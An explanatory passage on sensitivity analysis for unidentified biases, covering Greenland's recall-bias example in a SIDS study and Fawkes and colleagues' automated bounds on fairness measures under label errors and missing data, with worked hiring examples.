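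Critics can object that such an analysis only repeats the analyst's guesses. An example in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (Greenland, 2010) gives this objection some support. In a study of sudden infant death syndrome, 173 of 775 mothers whose babies had died reported taking antibiotics during pregnancy, compared with 134 of 797 other mothers. The odds ratio was 1.42, with a conventional interval from 1.11 to 1.83.

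Some mothers had probably misremembered whether they took antibiotics, so Greenland chose distributions for four quantities. One was the share of mothers who had actually taken antibiotics among those in the comparison group who reported none, probably between 5% and 20%. Another was the odds ratio between actual use and infant death among mothers who reported no use, probably between 0.25 and 4. After 250,000 draws, the median odds ratio for actual use was 1.19, with an interval from 0.37 to 3.42. When Greenland widened the assumed range for the odds ratio among mothers who reported no use to between 0.125 and 8, the interval widened to 0.20–6.1. Each interval was close to the range Greenland had assumed for that odds ratio.

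Greenland replies that the conventional interval also rests on a guess, namely that every mother reported her antibiotic use correctly, and that this guess is much less plausible. The range of 1.11–1.83 is narrow because of that assumption, not because of the data. The wide interval is useful because it shows how little can be concluded from the study about actual use. This argument justifies admitting uncertainty, but it does not make any particular choice of distribution correct.

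Better data can reduce the influence of the guesses. Researchers had checked the medical records of 428 of the mothers. If those records were accurate, the odds ratio was 1.21 (interval 0.79–1.87). Adding Greenland's distributions narrowed the interval only slightly, to 0.81–1.77, so the records mattered much more than the guesses. But the records showed only which drugs doctors had prescribed, so they couldn't confirm whether the women took them.

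Analysts can also try several distributions to see whether the answer changes. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) does this for trials in which a treatment may affect participants' social contacts and the data omit some connections between people. The average estimates of the effect on contacts were similar under three distributions for the number of missing connections. This agreement is reassuring only if the distributions cover the plausible possibilities.

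### Automated bounds on fairness measures

Fawkes and colleagues automated the calculation of bounds for measures of a model's fairness. The only data their method needs are each person's group, the recorded outcome and the model's prediction. The user draws a causal graph that includes the suspected biases, then chooses a *sensitivity parameter* to limit the amount of each bias. For measurement bias, the parameter is the share of labels that are wrong, and for selection bias, it is the share of the population missing from the data. For a policy such as a bank's interest rates, it is the policy's average effect on the outcome.

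A computer then searches for the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure among all causal models that match the data, the graph and those limits. The search is possible because each variable has only a few values. For example, if a yes-or-no variable depends on one other yes-or-no variable, it can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the other variable, or the opposite. Hidden causes, however many there are, only determine what proportion of people follow each pattern, so the unknowns are a finite list of proportions. If the search stops early, the bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

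A small example shows why these bounds can be so wide. An employer has data on 700 applicants in group 1, of whom 210 are labelled "qualified", and 300 in group 2, of whom 30 are. A model accepts 90% of the people labelled qualified in each group and 10% of the others, so it satisfies equalised odds.

Suppose up to 5% of the labels are wrong. The model accepted 27 of the 30 people labelled qualified in group 2. If those 27 labels are wrong, the only qualified people in the group are the three the model rejected, so its rejection rate for qualified applicants there is 100%. If the 21 people in group 1 who were labelled qualified but rejected are also mislabelled, the rate there is 0%. These 48 wrong labels, 4.8% of the data, raise the gap between the two groups' rates from 0 to 100 percentage points. This pattern of errors is very unlikely, but we cannot rule it out from the three columns.

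Fawkes and colleagues found an equally extreme bound in the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records. They trained a model to satisfy equalised odds and measured its unfairness as the larger of the between-group gaps in the two error rates. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people unobserved, the upper bound reached the measure's maximum. The model could therefore have been close to perfectly fair by this measure or as unfair as possible.

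Demographic parity is less fragile because it compares only acceptance rates, which do not depend on the labels. In the employer's data, the model accepts 54 of the 300 people in group 2, or 18%. Suppose 5% of the population, about 53 people, is missing from the data. Even if all of them belong to group 2 and the model would accept every one, the group's acceptance rate would rise only to about 30%.

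Fawkes and colleagues also tested 14 commonly used datasets. They trained 18 models on each, using three kinds of model under each of six fairness constraints. On average, demographic parity was the most robust measure. Predictive parity, which compares how often a given prediction is right in each group, was the most fragile, and error-rate measures came in between. The order varied between datasets. In some, including the law school and German credit data, the rate of missed positive cases was among the most fragile measures.

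The effects of two biases also combined differently depending on the measure. In the Adult data, the joint range for gaps in error rates was roughly the sum of the ranges for wrong labels and missing people. For predictive parity, the joint range was smaller than the sum, so adding the separate ranges would have overstated the uncertainty.

Stronger assumptions can make the bounds much narrower. Suppose the only wrong labels belong to qualified applicants whom managers overlooked at random within each group, much as in the earlier hiring example. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the miss rate, the share of qualified applicants who are missed, is then the same for the true labels as for the recorded ones, however many labels are wrong. The employer could therefore trust the recorded miss rate of 10% in both groups.

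Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding more, so that analysts can see which ones most affect the result. Here, an assumption about how managers made their mistakes narrows an almost useless range to a precise answer, and the employer would have to check that assumption with evidence from outside the dataset.
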